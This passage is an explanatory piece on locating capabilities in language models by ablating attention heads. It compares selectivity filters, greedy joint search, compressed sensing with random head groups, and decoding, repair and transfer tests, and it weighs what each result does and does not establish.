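The selectivity filter resembles the specificity gap, but it compares one head's effects on different tasks:

selectivity = damage to retrieval − average damage to three control tasks

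The control tasks are naming the website's category, explaining "IP", and doing a sum. A head's selectivity is the damage that ablating it does to retrieval minus the average damage to the control tasks. A head passes if its selectivity is above zero, which is a lenient threshold. If ablating a head does 0.10 nats of damage to retrieval, 0.27 to sums and none to the other two tasks, its selectivity is 0.01, so it passes even though it matters much more for sums. Subtracting the largest damage to any control task instead of the average, as Quirke did, would exclude it.

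The probe filter made a clear difference in some models. Kadir and colleagues trained a detector on the outputs of the 20 heads to recognise when a model was retrieving network information. It worked almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts but gave a false alarm on every retrieval question that came without a record. A detector trained on the final set gave no such false alarms in the three Qwen models but still gave one every time in both Gemma models. In the Qwen models, the filter had removed heads that respond to the wording of the question, but it apparently had not done so in the Gemma models.

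The detectors were also unreliable on more natural text. They correctly flagged all 25 cases that involved retrieving network information, but wrongly flagged 13 of 25 that didn't. In four of the five models, they flagged a question about a flight's gate number. The final heads may therefore help retrieve short, specific details of any kind. None of the three control tasks involves copying a number or code unrelated to networks, so the selectivity filter couldn't have ruled this out.

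To check the 20 heads from step 3, Kadir and colleagues ran a greedy joint search. It first zeroes the head whose removal does the most damage, then repeatedly zeroes whichever head adds the most further damage while the earlier ones stay off. It stops after ten heads, or when a new head adds less than 5% of the damage the first one did. Unlike a scan, this search can find a head whose loss matters only when its backup is also missing.

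The search found sets that did as much damage as the 20 heads but shared only three to five heads with them, which is roughly the overlap chance would produce. The search chose up to ten heads from the top 30 in the original scan, while the main procedure chose 20 from the top 50. If the main procedure had picked its 20 at random, about four of the search's ten would have been among them. The overlap therefore gives little reason to trust the particular heads on either list, although Kadir and colleagues take the result as evidence that the causal signal doesn't depend on the method.

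The search also wasn't an independent check on the scan, because it took its candidates from the scan's results. If two heads fully back each other up, both could rank below the top 30, and the search would miss them. A search that started from all the heads, or from a list made without ablation, would have been a stronger check.

Patching the whole final set gave better evidence. In Qwen3.5-4B, Kadir and colleagues copied the nine heads' outputs from the retrieval prompt, where the answer was an IP address or website name, into the prompt where the answer was the category. This raised the log-probability of the IP address or website name by 9.35 nats, while patching nine random heads lowered it by 1.03, so the nine heads clearly carry information about that answer. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.10 nats, and in three of the other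 models it had almost no effect. Those models gave the correct answer a probability close to 1, so a small loss would be hard to detect, but other heads may also have supplied the answer.

### Ablating random groups of heads

Scanning 1,152 heads one at a time takes 1,152 evaluations plus a baseline. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses fewer evaluations by ablating many heads at once. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers, in this case the effects of removing each head, from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are close to zero.

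Suppose removing heads A, B and C together lowers accuracy by 30 points, removing A, D and E also lowers it by 30, and removing B, D and F doesn't change it. The simplest explanation is that A accounts for the whole loss. C and E could each account for 30 points instead, but that would require two important heads.

The method does the same on a larger scale. It ablates random groups of heads, records the accuracy each time, and assumes that the heads' effects add up. It then uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the estimated effects and so tends to explain the results with few heads. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, each run zeroed about 20 of the 1,024 heads, so each head was off in about two of the 100 runs.

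The study compared this method with two kinds of scan on the GSM8K maths problems, using each to pick five heads. The full model solved 78.5% of the problems.

| Method | Evaluations | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, taking the top five | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Scan repeated after each pick | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| Random groups | 100 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

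The random groups matched the ordinary scan with about a tenth of the evaluations and came fairly close to the repeated scan with about a fiftieth. Over three random seeds, the average loss was somewhat smaller, at 40.6 points. Removing five random heads caused a loss of about 6 points.

However, the 100 evaluations don't include those needed to find the right settings. The study recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with three different group sizes, then keeping the combination that does the most damage. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the ordinary scan. The method therefore saves evaluations only if the researcher already knows roughly which settings work.

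The method also needs a filter to remove general-purpose heads. Removing L1H29 alone from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 77 points, more than removing all five maths heads did, and its score on the general benchmarks by 38. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On a set of programming tasks, it kept writing the same function for testing whether a number is prime, whatever the question. The study set aside heads like this that turned up for several different tasks, calling them universal heads. Without that step, a list of maths heads could have begun with a head that the model needs to produce coherent text.

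The shortlist is less stable than the accuracy figures suggest. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the ordinary scan's top five heads, and with 300 it found 53%. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage, and the study suggests that the other heads on the list matter much less. Those two also have the best independent support. Earlier researchers studying arithmetic in the same model found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second.

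The method removes heads in groups, but it does little to reveal backups because only 2% of the heads are off in each run. At that rate, a given pair would be off together in about one search in 25. Larger groups would test more pairs, but they could also damage the model so badly that the effects of individual heads would be hard to separate.

### Passing three tests and failing the fourth

A head can be selective, meaning that its removal harms one kind of task more than any other, and still fail a test of what it does. Quirke put selective heads through three more tests.

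- **Decoding.** Can a simple classifier identify the task from the heads' output?
- **Repair.** After zeroing a head, does restoring its original output on the same prompt undo the damage?
- **Transfer.** Does moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different calculation make the model do the original one?

One task tested in Qwen2.5-7B was time arithmetic, such as finding the time three hours before or after 2:00. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on this task and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. The task could also be decoded from the selected heads. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. These results are consistent with L0H0 carrying information from the question to later layers about whether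 to add or subtract, but they do not establish it.

If that were right, moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the addition answer. That answer's log-probability did rise by 1.209 nats, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts required the same calculation. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The head's output seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from, and the result gives no evidence that it carries an instruction to add.

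The three earlier tests didn't rule this out because a head that relays general information about the prompt would pass all of them. Removing it hurts performance, the task can be read from its output, and putting that output back helps. Passing all three tests is therefore much weaker evidence for a specific role than passing three independent tests would be. Without the control, even the transfer test would have seemed to confirm the role.

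None of the heads that Quirke tested transferred a calculation cleanly, but the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failed transfer doesn't prove that a model has no movable instruction. Quirke checked the method by adding a known task signal to a prompt that left the task unclear, which raised success from 27% to 80%. The same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Overriding a clear request may be too hard for this kind of patch, and the instruction could also be spread across MLP blocks or other heads.

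### Whether the located parts are the ones to edit

A shortlist may also be a poor guide to changing a model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* cites Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that editing the weights where a method locates a behaviour isn't always the most effective way to change it. They used causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method from the Eiffel Tower example, so their result doesn't directly show how well an ablation scan would predict where to edit.

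The maths heads in Llama were good targets for removing an ability, but the search had chosen them by measuring exactly that. The best place to teach the model a new fact or a different way to add may be somewhere else. Anyone who plans to edit a model should try the same edit on components outside the shortlist and compare the results.
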